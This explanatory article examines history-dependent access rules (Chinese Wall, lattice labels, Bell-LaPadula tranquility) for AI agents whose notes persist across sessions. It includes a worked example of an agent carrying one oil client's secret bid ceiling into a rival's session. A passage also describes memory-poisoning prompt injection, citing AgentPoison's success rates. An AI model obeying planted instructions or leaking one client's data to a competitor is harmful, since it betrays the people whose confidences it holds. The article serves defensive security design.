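# History-dependent access rules for AI agents with persistent memory

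## What are history-dependent access rules, and what do agents remember?

In computer security, access control determines who may do what with which data. A history-dependent access rule bases that decision on what the requester has accessed before. For example, a consultant who has read one company's confidential files may, for that reason alone, lose the right to open a competitor's. Computer scientists developed such rules decades ago for human staff and for programs downloaded from the web. These rules now matter for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out with software tools. Applying the rules to agents is more complicated because many agents keep notes from one task to the next.

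Suppose an advisory firm uses one AI agent for three clients: Oil Company A, Oil Company B and Bank A. The oil companies compete with each other but not with the bank. The agent reads client files, drafts reports, and keeps notes between tasks so that it does not start each one from scratch. The firm has promised each client that the client's plans will not reach a rival.

### Rules about the present request

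The standard vocabulary comes from the *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A subject is a party that asks to perform an operation (read, edit or delete) on an object, such as a file or a database record. An access control mechanism checks the request against a policy. The subject can be software, but software always acts on behalf of a person or organisation.

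Because of that last condition, it is useful to define a principal, which is the identity under which a subject acts. Separating "principal" from "subject" is useful for agents, though some glossaries treat the words as synonyms. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that tasks sharing one model can differ in identity and permissions. The firm's agent is one piece of software, but it can act as "this analyst, on the Oil Company A project" when an analyst has it draft a report for Oil Company A, and as someone else an hour later. A label is a security marking on a subject or object that states which restrictions apply to it, for example "Oil Company A, confidential".

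Most access rules depend only on the current request. In an example from Hu and colleagues, all nurse practitioners in a cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. The access control mechanism decides based on the nurse's job and department, the type of folder, and perhaps the time of day. The decision is the same whether the nurse has opened no records that morning or a thousand.

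An administrator can record an agent's history as an attribute by marking it "has read Oil Company A" after it reads the first file. The rule then still depends on the past, and someone has to decide when to remove the mark.

### Rules about the past

*History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary, 1998) proposed that when a web browser downloads and runs a program, the program's past behaviour should determine what it may do next. Browsers of the time either gave such a program full access or confined it to a sandbox where it could not open any local files. Under one of the paper's rules, a program may read local files as long as it has never opened a network connection, and may open a network connection as long as it has never read a local file. Either action is harmless alone, but a program that can do both could read a private document and send it away.

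To enforce this, the system needs to store only two yes-or-no values, one for "has read a file" and one for "has opened a connection". Together they form an access record, which is a record of what a subject has accessed that the system keeps to decide later requests.

Another of the paper's examples, closer to the advisory firm, is a hospital database with one table listing the dates and names of medical procedures and another listing patients' names and the dates they last came in. A program may read either table but not both, because matching the dates would reveal who had which treatment. Edjlali and colleagues call this a case of the Chinese Wall, a conflict-of-interest model. Röder, Tafreschi and Eckert write in *On flexible modeling of history-based access control policies for XML documents* that the model serves "to prevent the misuse of insider knowledge in the consulting business".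 Under a Chinese Wall, an agent that has opened Oil Company A's files may still open Bank A's but not Oil Company B's. In *Access Control Based on Execution History*, Abadi and Fournet (2003) applied a related idea inside a single running program, where the rights of a piece of code depend on which other code has already run.

Two requirements in the 1998 paper apply almost unchanged to agents. First, the history must persist. Otherwise an attacker can run several programs in a row that each follow the rule but together break it. Second, the history must be tied to an identity the program cannot discard. The paper's system, Deeds, computed a cryptographic fingerprint over all of a program's downloaded code, so the same code was always linked to the same history.

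An equivalent fingerprint for an AI agent is hard to find. The same model serves many customers, so a fingerprint of the model would combine all their histories into one. A new identifier for each conversation would instead give every task a clean record.

### What ends with a session

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines a model's context as the tokens (words and word fragments) it receives when it generates output. The context window is the maximum size of the context. To act, the model writes a structured request called a tool call, such as "read this file". The surrounding application executes the request and adds the result to the context. The model reads the result and makes another request, repeating this until the task is finished. A client's board paper and a user's instruction therefore both reach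 the model as text in the same context.

A session is one run of an agent's work, usually a single conversation or task with its own context window. When the session ends, its context is lost, and in ordinary use the work has not changed the model itself. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic, whose models run many of these agents, as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

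Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep state, why it was convenient for security that agents reset after every task. The past is irrelevant to such an agent, so a designer can reason about one task at a time. If the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised, the agent is behaving as it should. An access record can safely reset with the session as long as the agent also loses whatever it read and has not saved a copy somewhere. Many access rules for agents still reset with each session, although the agents often no longer do.

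### What agents keep

Persistent memory is information that an agent system stores in one session and can load in a later one. A larger context window is not persistent memory. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that it improves recall within a session but does not by itself carry anything into the next. Persistent memory takes several forms, which differ considerably in how easy it is to trace a stored item to its source.

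The simplest form of agent memory is a saved note. Anthropic's memory tool, introduced in 2025, lets a model create, read, edit and delete files in a dedicated directory, which the customer's own application stores. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with a fresh context window but loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever is smaller, of an index of notes that the agent wrote earlier. It keeps one notes directory per code repository. It deletes old conversation transcripts after a set period, but the notes stay until the user or the agent removes them. A note can therefore outlast the transcript that would show what the agent had been reading when it wrote the note.

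Other systems keep searchable records of past work, and *Drawing on Memory* (2026) describes two of them. MemGPT, later developed as Letta, has a searchable conversation history and a long-term archive. Mem0 extracts facts from conversations and stores each with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a later question can find records with similar content. Searching by similarity is awkward for the advisory firm, because a question about Oil Company B's gas field is very likely to match a record about Oil Company A's.

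When a context window fills up, the system can condense its contents into a summary, and the agent continues from there. Anthropic describes this process as compaction. It happens within a session, so compaction alone is not persistent memory, but a summary that the system saves or reloads later becomes part of persistent memory. A summary is also a derived item, meaning a stored item made from other information. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), warns that compaction loses details and that a mistaken conclusion can survive after the material behind it has left the context. If the agent worked on two clients in one long session, a single summary may cover both.

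User profiles take derivation further. ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, saved individual facts during a conversation, usually on a strong cue such as "remember that". Since 2025, ChatGPT has also had a background process that draws on many past chats at once. OpenAI's *Dreaming* presents a new and more capable version of this process. It updates stored information over time, so that, for example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Sources can include files and connected email as well as chats. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* help page, the summary that users can inspect may not list every detail or source that the system can draw on.

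The least familiar form is a reused model cache. As a model reads text, it computes intermediate numbers, called keys and values, for each token, and a system can store these to avoid reading the same text again. Lin and colleagues describe a recommender system that keeps a user's profile in this form across requests. They also report an experiment in which a model made different decisions when it used a stored cache than when it read the same visible text afresh, because the cache carried information from the context in which the system had built it. A reviewer who read only the text would not have found that information. This is the worst case for access control, but it is still unusual, because most agent memory is text that a person can open.

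### One fact in two sessions

A single fact is easy to follow with the memory tool because every step is a visible request. Suppose an analyst asks the firm's agent on Monday for a financing plan for Oil Company A.

1. The agent makes a tool call to read a board paper. The application returns the text, which contains the highest price the company will pay for a certain gas field: $2.4 billion. The access record now shows that this session has read Oil Company A's data.
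2. The agent makes another tool call, this time to create a file called "gas_valuations" in its memory directory. The note reads: "Field likely to sell for up to $2.4 billion; serious buyer wants to close before June."
3. The session ends. The context disappears, and so does the access record, if the rule is one that resets. The file remains.
4. On Thursday another analyst opens a new session and asks what Oil Company B should offer for the same field. The agent lists its memory directory, sees a relevant file name and opens the file.
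5. The note enters the new context as an ordinary tool result. The agent suggests an offer of $2.5 billion.

The agent didn't use any of Oil Company A's documents in Thursday's session. A rule that checks which client files the agent has opened in *this session* permits every step, because those files all belong to Oil Company B. The note doesn't contain Oil Company A's name, so a search for the name would miss it.

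Step 4 also requires only ordinary behaviour. Anthropic's *Memory tool* page shows that when a developer switches on the tool, the system automatically adds an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else and a warning that unsaved progress may be lost. Anthropic adds that Claude usually refuses to write sensitive information to memory, and recommends that developers who need stronger guarantees strip such data before saving. This advice is sensible for passwords but harder to apply to a likely sale price, because the price looks like something a diligent assistant should write down and is sensitive only if one particular reader sees it.

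### Two harms

The harm in this example is that confidential data reaches the wrong party, which can happen without an attacker or a malfunction. Oil Company B never sees the board paper, and the agent may never say where the figure came from, but an offer set just above the rival's ceiling is still based on the secret. Ding and colleagues list this among the failures that persistence introduces, since private memory can leak across users or sessions when nothing enforces its scope. Withdrawing the agent's access to the original files afterwards is a weak remedy because, as Zhou and Zhang observe, revocation can block future reads, but information that a workflow has already stored needs separate controls on its use and release. Similarly, OpenAI explains that disconnecting an app from ChatGPT stops future access to it but does not delete past conversations that already used its content.

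The other harm comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. A history-dependent rule can limit the damage, for example by refusing payments or outgoing messages once an agent has read untrusted material. Memory lets the attack persist across sessions. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that summarises a manipulated web page into its memory during routine browsing, and the stored item steers its choice of tools days or weeks later. By then the page is no longer part of the agent's input, so a filter on current input misses the attack. In one attack they survey, AgentPoison, corrupting under 0.1% of the stored material gave a success rate above 80%. AgentPoison generously assumes that the attacker can write to the store directly, but the survey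 also covers attacks that need only ordinary queries, or only control of a page the agent happens to visit. If the access record resets while the planted note survives, the note can still influence the agent after the restriction has lapsed.

Confidentiality is the main concern in what follows. Planted instructions come in where the same record would guard against both.

Researchers have so far put more effort into making agent memory work than into controlling it. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found more on accumulating and retrieving stored state than on governing it, recovering it or giving it up. This gap leaves the advisory firm to decide which past accesses should still count when a new session starts. If none do, Thursday's session goes through as described. If all of them always count, one afternoon's work for Oil Company A permanently bars the agent from Oil Company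 B, even if the firm has wiped every note the agent made that day, and the firm will soon look for a way around its own rule.

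## What does the Chinese Wall model require?

Under the Chinese Wall model, a subject that opens one company's files is permanently barred from the files of that company's competitors, but not from those of other companies. In the example used in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989), a subject that has opened only Oil Company A's files may still open Bank A's, but not Oil Company B's. The paper formalised a code of practice for market analysts in British finance. The code had the force of law in the United Kingdom, and a firm that implemented it correctly had a defence against certain criminal charges.

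### The read rule

The model arranges data in three levels. The lowest level consists of objects, which are files that each concern a single company. All the objects about one company form a company dataset, and all the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. The two oil companies' datasets therefore share a class, while Bank A's dataset is alone in the class of banks. For any object o, x(o) is its conflict-of-interest class and y(o) is its company dataset. The first axiom, A1, is that two objects in the same dataset are always in the same class, so a company cannot belong to two classes.

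The access record is a table called N, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. The cell N(s, o) is true if subject s has or has had access to object o. Each time the system grants a request for a new object, it sets the matching cell to true, and nothing in the model sets it back to false.

The read rule, A2, uses this table. A subject may access an object r if and only if, for every object c that it has already accessed,

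x(c) ≠ x(r) or y(c) = y(r).

A subject may open a file only if each file it opened earlier either comes from a different conflict-of-interest class or concerns the same company as the new file. Axiom A3 sets every cell of N to false at first, and axiom A4 grants any request from a subject whose row is still entirely false.

Suppose the advisory firm's agent is a single subject with an empty row, and it makes four requests.

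1. It asks for Oil Company A's board paper. The row is empty, so the system grants the request.
2. It asks for Bank A's loan file. The only earlier file concerns an oil company, which is in a different class, so the system grants this too.
3. It asks for Oil Company B's drilling plan. The loan file is no obstacle, but the board paper is in the same class and concerns a different company. The system denies the request.
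4. It asks for Oil Company A's accounts. The board paper concerns the same company and the loan file is in a different class, so the system grants the request.

Now suppose the agent starts again with an empty row and asks for Oil Company B's drilling plan first. The system grants that request and, as before, the one for Bank A's loan file, but it denies access to Oil Company A's board paper, which was available in the first run. It doesn't matter whether the agent opens the bank's file before or after the oil company's. Brewer and Nash call the policy "a subtle combination of free choice and mandatory control".

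The Chinese Wall model also requires each subject to be a human user. If each combination of a user and a running program had its own row in the access history, a user could open one oil company's files with one program and a rival's with another. A rule that gives each agent session its own row has the same weakness.

### What the read rule guarantees

Brewer and Nash prove three theorems from these axioms. By T1, once a subject has accessed an object, the only other objects it can access are in the same company dataset or in a different conflict-of-interest class. By T2, a subject can have access to at most one company dataset in each class. The proof of T2 is short:

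1. Suppose T2 is false. Then some subject s has accessed two objects, a and b, that belong to different companies in the same class. So x(a) = x(b) and y(a) ≠ y(b).
2. One of the two accesses came first. Call that object a.
3. When s asked for b, the cell N(s, a) was already true. Under A2, the system could grant the request only if x(a) ≠ x(b) or y(a) = y(b).
4. Step 1 rules out both conditions, so the system must have denied the request. This contradicts the assumption that s accessed b.

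A session reset breaks the proof at step 3. If the system clears the row after s has opened a, it has nothing to compare b with, so it grants the request for b.

In *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) checked all of Brewer and Nash's theorems with an automated solver for set theory and a proof assistant. They found that T2 requires the accesses already in the record to satisfy the read rule, a premise the original paper left unstated. If the initial record has a row that lists both oil companies, T2 is already false.

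Under T3, if a conflict-of-interest class contains k company datasets, a firm needs at least k subjects before every dataset has someone who can read it. The firm may need more, because subjects choose freely. In Brewer and Nash's example, an advisory firm has two oil clients, so it needs at least two subjects for them. It has five analysts who each cover a different car maker, but all five have chosen to work on Oil Company A, which leaves nobody for Oil Company B. A second agent is much cheaper than a second analyst, but it is only usefully a separate subject if it doesn't load the first agent's notes.

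### Sanitized data and the write rule

Analysts often need to compare companies, but under the read rule they cannot compare competitors. Brewer and Nash therefore reserve one special dataset, y₀, for sanitized information from all companies. Under A5, y₀ is the only dataset in its conflict-of-interest class, so it conflicts with no other dataset and everyone can read it.

Sanitizing information means disguising it so that a reader cannot tell which company it came from. Brewer and Nash note that this works only if there is enough data to keep someone from inferring the source. An average of two oil companies' bids would not be enough, since anyone who knows one bid can calculate the other. Brewer and Nash assume that adequate sanitization is possible and do not specify a method.

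The read rule also has a gap involving two users. User-A has access to Oil Company A and Bank A, while User-B has access to Oil Company B and Bank A. Both comply with A2. User-A reads information from Oil Company A's files and writes it into one of Bank A's files. User-B opens that file, as the read rule permits, and now has information about both oil companies.

The write rule, A6, closes this gap. A subject may write to an object b only if the read rule allows it to access b, and only if it cannot read any object a for which

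y(a) ≠ y(b) and y(a) ≠ y₀.

The second condition denies write access to any subject that can read unsanitized information from a different company's dataset. User-A can read Oil Company A's files, so User-A cannot write to Bank A's files.

Brewer and Nash use this rule to derive T4, which states that unsanitized information stays within its own company dataset, while sanitized information can flow anywhere. Information moves between two files only when a subject reads one and writes to the other. The write rule allows this only if both files are in the same dataset or the file being read is sanitized. A longer chain of reads and writes consists of such steps, so it cannot carry a company's unsanitized information out of its dataset either.

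Capozucca and colleagues found T4 the hardest theorem to state precisely because Brewer and Nash never define a flow of information. They say Brewer and Nash "just jump to their desired conclusion". Their own definition is based on the order in which reads and writes happen, and they use it to prove the theorem by induction on the length of the chain. They also give an example in which information travels along a chain of files even though the rules never permitted all the steps at the same time. A system that checks only current permissions would miss that flow.

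The write rule also covers an agent's notes if the system treats each memory file as a labeled object. Monday's note about the gas field, for example, drew on Oil Company A's board paper. A6 blocks the agent from saving that note in a shared memory directory outside Oil Company A's dataset. The agent can save it inside the dataset, but any subject that later opens it loses access to Oil Company B's files.

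Brewer and Nash leave some doubt about how strict the write rule is. In the main text, a subject loses write access if it "can" read another company's unsanitized data. In the formal annex, only objects that the subject has already accessed count. Sharifi (2013), in *On the Design and Testing of Authorization Systems*, took the main text literally, so that files the subject could open but hasn't opened also count. He proved that a subject could then write to a company's files only if all the unsanitized data in the system belonged to a single conflict-of-interest class. On this reading, the firm's agent could not write to Oil Company A's files, because Bank A is also a client and its files are available. The annex version is more sensible to adopt, and it is enough for T4.

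### Sandhu's objection

Even the annex version is very restrictive. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, pointed out that a subject that has read data from two companies "cannot write at all". Suppose the agent has read files from both Oil Company A and Bank A. Because it has read the bank's files, it cannot write to the oil company's, and vice versa. Having read either company's files also prevents it from writing to the sanitized dataset. Sandhu considered this unacceptable for any system meant to be more than "a read-only repository of confidential information".

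A subject can also lose write access unexpectedly. Capozucca and colleagues describe a subject that is reading and editing one company's files, then opens a file in another class and can no longer edit the first company's files. They suggest warning the user beforehand, since some users would rather skip the new file and keep working. They also mention that an existing Chinese Wall implementation for Unix omits this write rule and uses its own mechanism.

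Sandhu traced the problem to Brewer and Nash's use of "subject" for both people and programs. The write rule helps against a Trojan horse, a program that does its visible job while secretly copying data, but not against a dishonest consultant, who can leak a secret by telephone. Sandhu concluded that a firm must trust its consultants and apply the write rule only to the programs that run on their behalf.

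An AI agent does not fit neatly into this division. It is a program, and planted instructions can turn it into something like a Trojan horse. But an agent with persistent memory also carries knowledge from one job to the next, as a consultant does. Sandhu's model allows for what a consultant remembers because the firm trusts the consultant, and that reason does not apply to an agent's memory.

### Labels that rise and sessions that do not

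In Sandhu's remedy, the history belongs to the user, and each session runs under a principal with a fixed label. The user can work for several clients, but a program started in one session is limited to that session's label.

A label is a list with one place for each conflict-of-interest class. For the advisory firm, the first place is for oil companies, with 1 for Oil Company A and 2 for Oil Company B. The second place is for banks, with 1 for Bank A. In either place, ⊥ (read as "bottom") means no information from that class. Oil Company A's files then have the label [1, ⊥], Oil Company B's have [2, ⊥], and Bank A's have [⊥, 1]. Public information has [⊥, ⊥].

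Unlike Brewer and Nash, Sandhu allows one object to contain information from several companies, as long as they don't compete. A memo about Oil Company A's loan from Bank A would have the label [1, 1], where the first number identifies the oil company and the second identifies the bank. No ordinary label can describe a memo about both oil companies, because each position holds only one value. Sandhu labels all such forbidden mixtures SYSHIGH. No subject may hold that label, so nobody can read them.

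Two definitions turn these labels into access rules. The first is dominance. One label dominates another if the two agree in every place where the second label is not ⊥. So [1, 1] dominates [1, ⊥], [⊥, 1] and [⊥, ⊥], and SYSHIGH dominates everything. Information may flow from a label to any label that dominates it, for example from [1, ⊥] to [1, 1], but not in the other direction. (One worked example in Sandhu's paper has the direction reversed, contrary to the paper's own definition.)

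The other definition is the least upper bound, the lowest label that dominates two given labels. Any combination of their contents must carry this label. Two labels are compatible if, in every place, they are equal or at least one of them is ⊥. Their least upper bound then has, in each place, the value that is not ⊥, while the least upper bound of incompatible labels is SYSHIGH.

Suppose Oil Company A has the label [1, ⊥] and Bank A has the label [⊥, 1]. The labels are compatible because one of the two values in each position is ⊥. Their least upper bound takes the other value, 1, in each position, which gives [1, 1].

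The two oil companies have the labels [1, ⊥] and [2, ⊥]. The first entries, 1 and 2, differ and neither is ⊥, so the labels are incompatible and their least upper bound is SYSHIGH.

The user's label is a high-water mark, which rises to cover everything the user has read and never falls. A new user's label is [⊥, ⊥]. It becomes [1, ⊥] after the user reads Oil Company A's files, and [1, 1] after the user then reads Bank A's. Reading Oil Company B's files would raise the label to SYSHIGH, so the system refuses access. Brewer and Nash's read rule produces the same decisions.

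The difference lies in how the user works from day to day. A user whose label is [1, 1] can log in under any label that [1, 1] dominates, and the label of that session stays fixed. A program in the session may read an object if the session's label dominates the object's label. It may write to an object if the object's label dominates the session's. Sandhu notes that a system can also take a stricter line and let programs write only to objects with exactly the session's label. Under the stricter option, the user's four principals have these rights:

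| Session label | Programs may read | Programs may write |
|---|---|---|
| [⊥, ⊥] | Public information | Public information |
| [1, ⊥] | Public information and Oil Company A's files | Oil Company A's files |
| [⊥, 1] | Public information and Bank A's files | Bank A's files |
| [1, 1] | All of the above, plus joint documents | Joint documents on Oil Company A and Bank A |

An analyst can therefore edit Oil Company A's report in the morning and Bank A's in the afternoon, which Brewer and Nash's rules forbid. The two-user leak still fails. A program in the morning session can read the oil company's secrets but cannot write to the bank's files. If the system allows writing to higher labels, the program might put the secrets into a joint document labelled [1, 1], but User-B, whose label is [2, 1], can never open it.

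The scheme depends on the joint documents because, as Sharifi observes, a session labelled [1, 1] could not write to any object if every object belonged to a single company. Sandhu therefore keeps the harsh restriction but applies it to the session instead of the person, so the user can escape it by logging in again under a narrower label. *FreeBSD Mandatory Access Control Usage for Implementing Enterprise Security Policies* (2007) shows how to translate such labels into the access controls of an existing operating system, though it advises checking each organisation's policy for feasibility first.

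### Can fixed labels express the policy?

Brewer and Nash argued that the Bell-LaPadula model "cannot" represent the Chinese Wall correctly. Bell-LaPadula is a military security model in which labels on subjects and objects determine who may read and write what. To imitate a Chinese Wall with fixed labels, an administrator would have to choose one company per class for each user in advance. With three classes of three companies each, there are 27 possible combinations for each user.

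Suppose User-B falls ill, and management wants User-A to take over one of User-B's companies, but User-A has clearance for a competitor. The transfer is safe if User-A has never opened the competitor's files and unsafe otherwise, but a clearance shows only what User-A was allowed to open. The administrator could instead clear every user for every company, but then nothing would stop a user from reading two rivals' files. Brewer and Nash argue that fixed labels can either let users choose freely which company's files to read first or bar them from then reading a rival's, but can't do both.

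Sandhu set out to refute this, and every session in the lattice scheme does follow the Bell-LaPadula rules for reading and writing. But in a footnote to an earlier version, *A Lattice Interpretation of the Chinese Wall Policy* (1992), Sandhu concedes that "the original Bell-LaPadula model is inadequate to express the Chinese Wall policy". According to the footnote, the model needs to be extended with user labels that rise over time and a careful distinction between users, principals and subjects. The journal version, published two months later, omits the footnote.

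The concession settles most of the dispute. The rising user label is a shortened form of the user's row in N that lists companies instead of individual files, and the read rule needs only the companies. Without that label, Sandhu's system could not answer the question about the sick colleague either. Brewer and Nash were right that fixed labels cannot replace a history, but the history can be very small and standard machinery can handle everything else, as Sandhu argued. A developer could run every agent session under a fixed label, but would still need a record that outlasts the sessions. Changing labels safely while a system is running is a separate problem, which the rising user label largely avoids because the labels on objects stay the same.

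### When competitors do not form classes

Tsau Young Lin's *Chinese wall security policy* (1989), published the same year as Brewer and Nash's paper, challenged the idea of conflict-of-interest classes. Sorting companies into separate classes works only if competition is transitive, meaning that if one company competes with a second and the second competes with a third, the first also competes with the third. Real competition often doesn't meet this condition.

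Suppose the advisory firm also works for Solar Company, which builds solar farms, and Energy Company, which drills for oil and builds solar farms. Energy Company competes with both Oil Company A and Solar Company, which do not compete with each other. If the firm puts all three in one class, an agent that has read Oil Company A's files needlessly loses access to Solar Company's. If it groups Energy Company only with Oil Company A, an agent may read the files of both Energy Company and Solar Company, even though they compete. Putting Energy Company in two classes would violate A1.

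Gupta's master's project, *Chinese Wall Security Policy* (2009), which Lin supervised, illustrates the point with the Cold War. The United States and the United Kingdom were each in conflict with the Soviet Union, but not with each other. Gupta concludes that Brewer and Nash's theory "collapses". A later book chapter, *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, refers to a major flaw in Brewer and Nash's proof.

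These verdicts are too harsh. The theorems hold for any set of companies that falls into separate classes, as the machine-checked proofs confirm. The flaw is that many real sets of companies don't. Gupta also overcorrects by making conflict "anti-transitive", which would mean that two companies with a common competitor never compete with each other. This would rule out three oil companies that all compete.

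To fix this, the firm keeps a list of pairs of competing companies, and the system denies a request if the subject has already accessed data from any competitor of the requested company. Capozucca and colleagues report that this more general form is now widely accepted, and that the Unix implementation uses a table of such pairs. T2 and T3 refer to classes, so they must be restated. T3 would require three subjects if all three energy clients were in one class, but with a list of pairs two are enough, because one subject can serve both Oil Company A and Solar Company. Sandhu's labels have one place per class, so they also need modification to handle overlapping conflicts. A label could instead be a set of company names, which the system checks against the list.

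### Blocking only what would break the policy

Sharifi and Tripunitara (2013), in *Least-restrictive enforcement of the Chinese wall security policy*, asked how permissive a system can be while still keeping competitors' information apart. Sharifi's thesis, which gives the method and its proofs, distinguishes the policy from the rules that enforce it. The policy is that information from two competitors must not reach the same subject. Enforcement is least-restrictive if the system can reach every state that satisfies the policy. Brewer and Nash's write rule does not meet this standard because it blocks many harmless writes.

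In Sharifi's method, every subject and every object has a set of company names. A new subject's set is empty, and a new object's set contains its own company. When a subject asks to read an object, the system combines the two sets. If the combined set contains two competitors, the system denies the request. Otherwise it allows the read, and the subject's set becomes the combined set. Writing works the same way, except that the object's set grows. Sharifi proves that this procedure allows a sequence of actions if and only if the result doesn't violate the policy. The procedure needs only the list of competing pairs, not conflict-of-interest classes.

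The two-user leak shows how the method differs from the write rule. The system lets User-A write Oil Company A's information into Bank A's file, and the file's set becomes {Oil Company A, Bank A}. User-B has already read Oil Company B's files. When User-B tries to open the bank's file, the system denies the request because the combined set would contain both oil companies. This protects Oil Company A's information, but User-B loses access to the bank's file because of what User-A wrote.

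Sharifi proves that under any least-restrictive method, one subject's actions can limit what others may do. Brewer and Nash's rules and Sandhu's never have that effect. Under these older rules, though, an agent at the advisory firm often can't save its work where it tries to. Sharifi's rules let it save more freely, but one careless note may block a colleague from opening a client's file.

Sharifi counts flows that passed through files and subjects that no longer exist, because whoever read a deleted file still has the information. In the procedure, deleting a file therefore leaves the reader's set unchanged.

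The method can lose track of what an agent has read when a session ends. Sharifi follows Sandhu in treating a subject as a running program that the system can create and destroy. A destroyed subject's set disappears, and its successor starts with an empty one. If each agent session is a subject, the same agent can read Oil Company A's files in one session and Oil Company B's in the next. The sets on the memory files survive, so Monday's note would carry at least Oil Company A's name. Once Thursday's session opened the note, the system would deny access to Oil Company B's files. This protection depends on the system updating the note's set when the agent writes the note.

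### Where the record starts

All of these models assume that a new subject or user starts with no relevant knowledge. Brewer and Nash state this as A3, and add that, for the computer's purposes, a user possesses only information that is held on the computer and that the user has accessed before. Sharifi requires the method to be in use from the time the system is empty, because otherwise someone would have to set up the starting record to match what had already happened.

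Sandhu is the most explicit about what users have already seen elsewhere, noting in a footnote that a new user's label of [⊥, ⊥] is correct only if the user arrives with a "clean slate". Someone who has seen company information in another system "should enter with an appropriate label reflecting the extent of this prior exposure".

An agent that loads saved notes starts with information from earlier sessions. Thursday's session had Oil Company A's price ceiling in its memory directory, so under Sandhu's condition it should have started at [1, ⊥]. The system would then have refused its first request for Oil Company B's files. If the directory also held notes from earlier work for Oil Company B, the starting label would have to cover both companies. Only SYSHIGH does, and Sandhu's rules allow no subject to hold that label, so the firm could not start a session with that memory.

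## When can a security label change without leaking information?

When a label stops its agent from starting work, the advisory firm will be tempted to lower the label and carry on. In the 1980s, computer scientists argued about when a system may change a label, focusing on the Bell-LaPadula model, whose read and write rules Sandhu uses in his Chinese Wall lattice. In *Security Policies*, Anderson, Stajano and Lee trace the model to 1973 and to the US Air Force's worries about secrets on shared computers.

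### Secure states and the Basic Security Theorem

The Bell and La Padula model represents a computer as a machine that moves from one state to the next. A state lists the objects each subject has open, the accesses the permission table allows, and the labels of all subjects and objects. It omits the contents of the files, as Rushby (1986) points out in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*.

Each subject has a clearance, which is the highest label it may work under, and a current level, which can be lower. The original labels combine a military rank such as Secret with codewords, but Sandhu's Chinese Wall labels work just as well. A state is secure if it passes three tests:

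1. **Simple security property.** A subject may have an object open for reading only if the subject's clearance dominates the object's label.
2. ***-property (pronounced "star property").** A subject may read only objects whose labels its current level dominates, and may write only to objects whose labels dominate its current level.
3. **Discretionary security property.** The permission table must list every access.

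Security engineers often call the simple security property "no read up" and the *-property "no write down". The *-property is meant to stop Trojan horses from copying secrets into files that anyone can open. Programs that the designers trust not to do this are exempt.

Bell and LaPadula then stated the Basic Security Theorem. A system is secure if and only if it starts in a secure state, no step adds access that fails the tests under the new labels, and every step removes any existing access that the new labels have made improper.

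### The same theorem for an insecure model

*A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (McLean, 1985) showed that the theorem is not a reason to trust the model, though some people in the field had taken it as one. McLean reversed the write rule, so that a subject may write to an object only if the subject's current level dominates the object's label. Under the reversed rule, a program can copy secret information into an unclassified file.

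The matching theorem for this model is just as easy to prove:

1. The first state passes the tests, by assumption.
2. Suppose some later state passes. The next state could fail only if the step added an improper access or kept an old one that new labels had made improper.
3. The theorem's two conditions exclude both possibilities, so the next state passes too, and so does every state after it.

The proof never uses the meaning of "improper". Rushby adds that one can construct such a theorem for any computer-checkable property of a state. For example, a rule that no subject may have more than three files open would have its own Basic Security Theorem. The theorem is true, but it gives no reason to prefer one set of rules to another.

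McLean acknowledged that Bell and LaPadula had wanted only to show that security is inductive, meaning that checking each step is enough to cover the whole run, and that others had made the larger claim for them.

### System Z

The reversed rule was obviously wrong, so a defender of the model could reply that nobody would choose it. Two years later, in *Reasoning About Security Models*, McLean kept Bell and LaPadula's own rules and described System Z, which obeys them but protects nothing. System Z has only one kind of action, which it performs whenever a subject requests any access to any object.

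Suppose the advisory firm ran System Z. The agent is cleared only for public information, [⊥, ⊥], and the board paper has Oil Company A's label, [1, ⊥]. Nothing is open, so the first state is secure.

1. The agent asks to read the board paper.
2. The system lowers the label of every subject and every object to [⊥, ⊥].
3. It enters the agent's permission in the table.
4. It opens the board paper and adds the access to the list of current accesses.

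The new state passes all three tests. The agent and the board paper have the same label, so the agent isn't reading up, and the permission table lists the access. Every later request also produces a state that passes. System Z therefore satisfies the theorem and counts as secure, although any subject can read any file by asking for it.

The tests compare labels within a single state. They do not compare a file's label with its previous one, so they cannot detect that the board paper became public only because someone wanted to read it. McLean concluded that a definition of security must also restrict the steps between states.

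McLean's attempt at such a restriction requires each step to change either the labels or the accesses, but not both. That excludes System Z, which changes both in one step. McLean admitted that the restriction was still too lax, because a system could lower an object's label while nobody had the object open. A slower System Z could make the board paper public in one step and open it in the next, and both steps would satisfy the restriction.

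### Bell's reply

Bell replied in 1988, in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, conceding that a system with System Z's rule meets the model's definition of security but denying that this was a flaw. The model was a tool for analysing designs, and its definition covered three aspects of security without claiming to cover them all. A designer who finds such a rule in a system and does not want it can remove it. Bell wrote that the missing prohibition was the principle of tranquility, which one of the original 1973 volumes had included. Under that principle, the labels of objects do not change after the initial state.

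McLean had worked from the 1976 report, which doesn't mention tranquility and includes an example rule that lets a subject change an object's label. Bell also had a document to support him. As Anderson and colleagues summarise the dispute, Bell thought System Z did something the model does not allow, while McLean thought the model never ruled it out.

McLean had the stronger practical argument, because people relied on the disputed definition to protect secrets. Bell compared the disagreement to one over rival definitions of the greatest common divisor, which differ without any of them being wrong. McLean quotes the US Defense Department's 1983 criteria for evaluating secure systems, according to which the *-property "is sufficient to prevent the compromise of information by Trojan Horse attacks". System Z is a counterexample, since it satisfies the *-property but doesn't prevent such compromise.

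### Strong and weak tranquility

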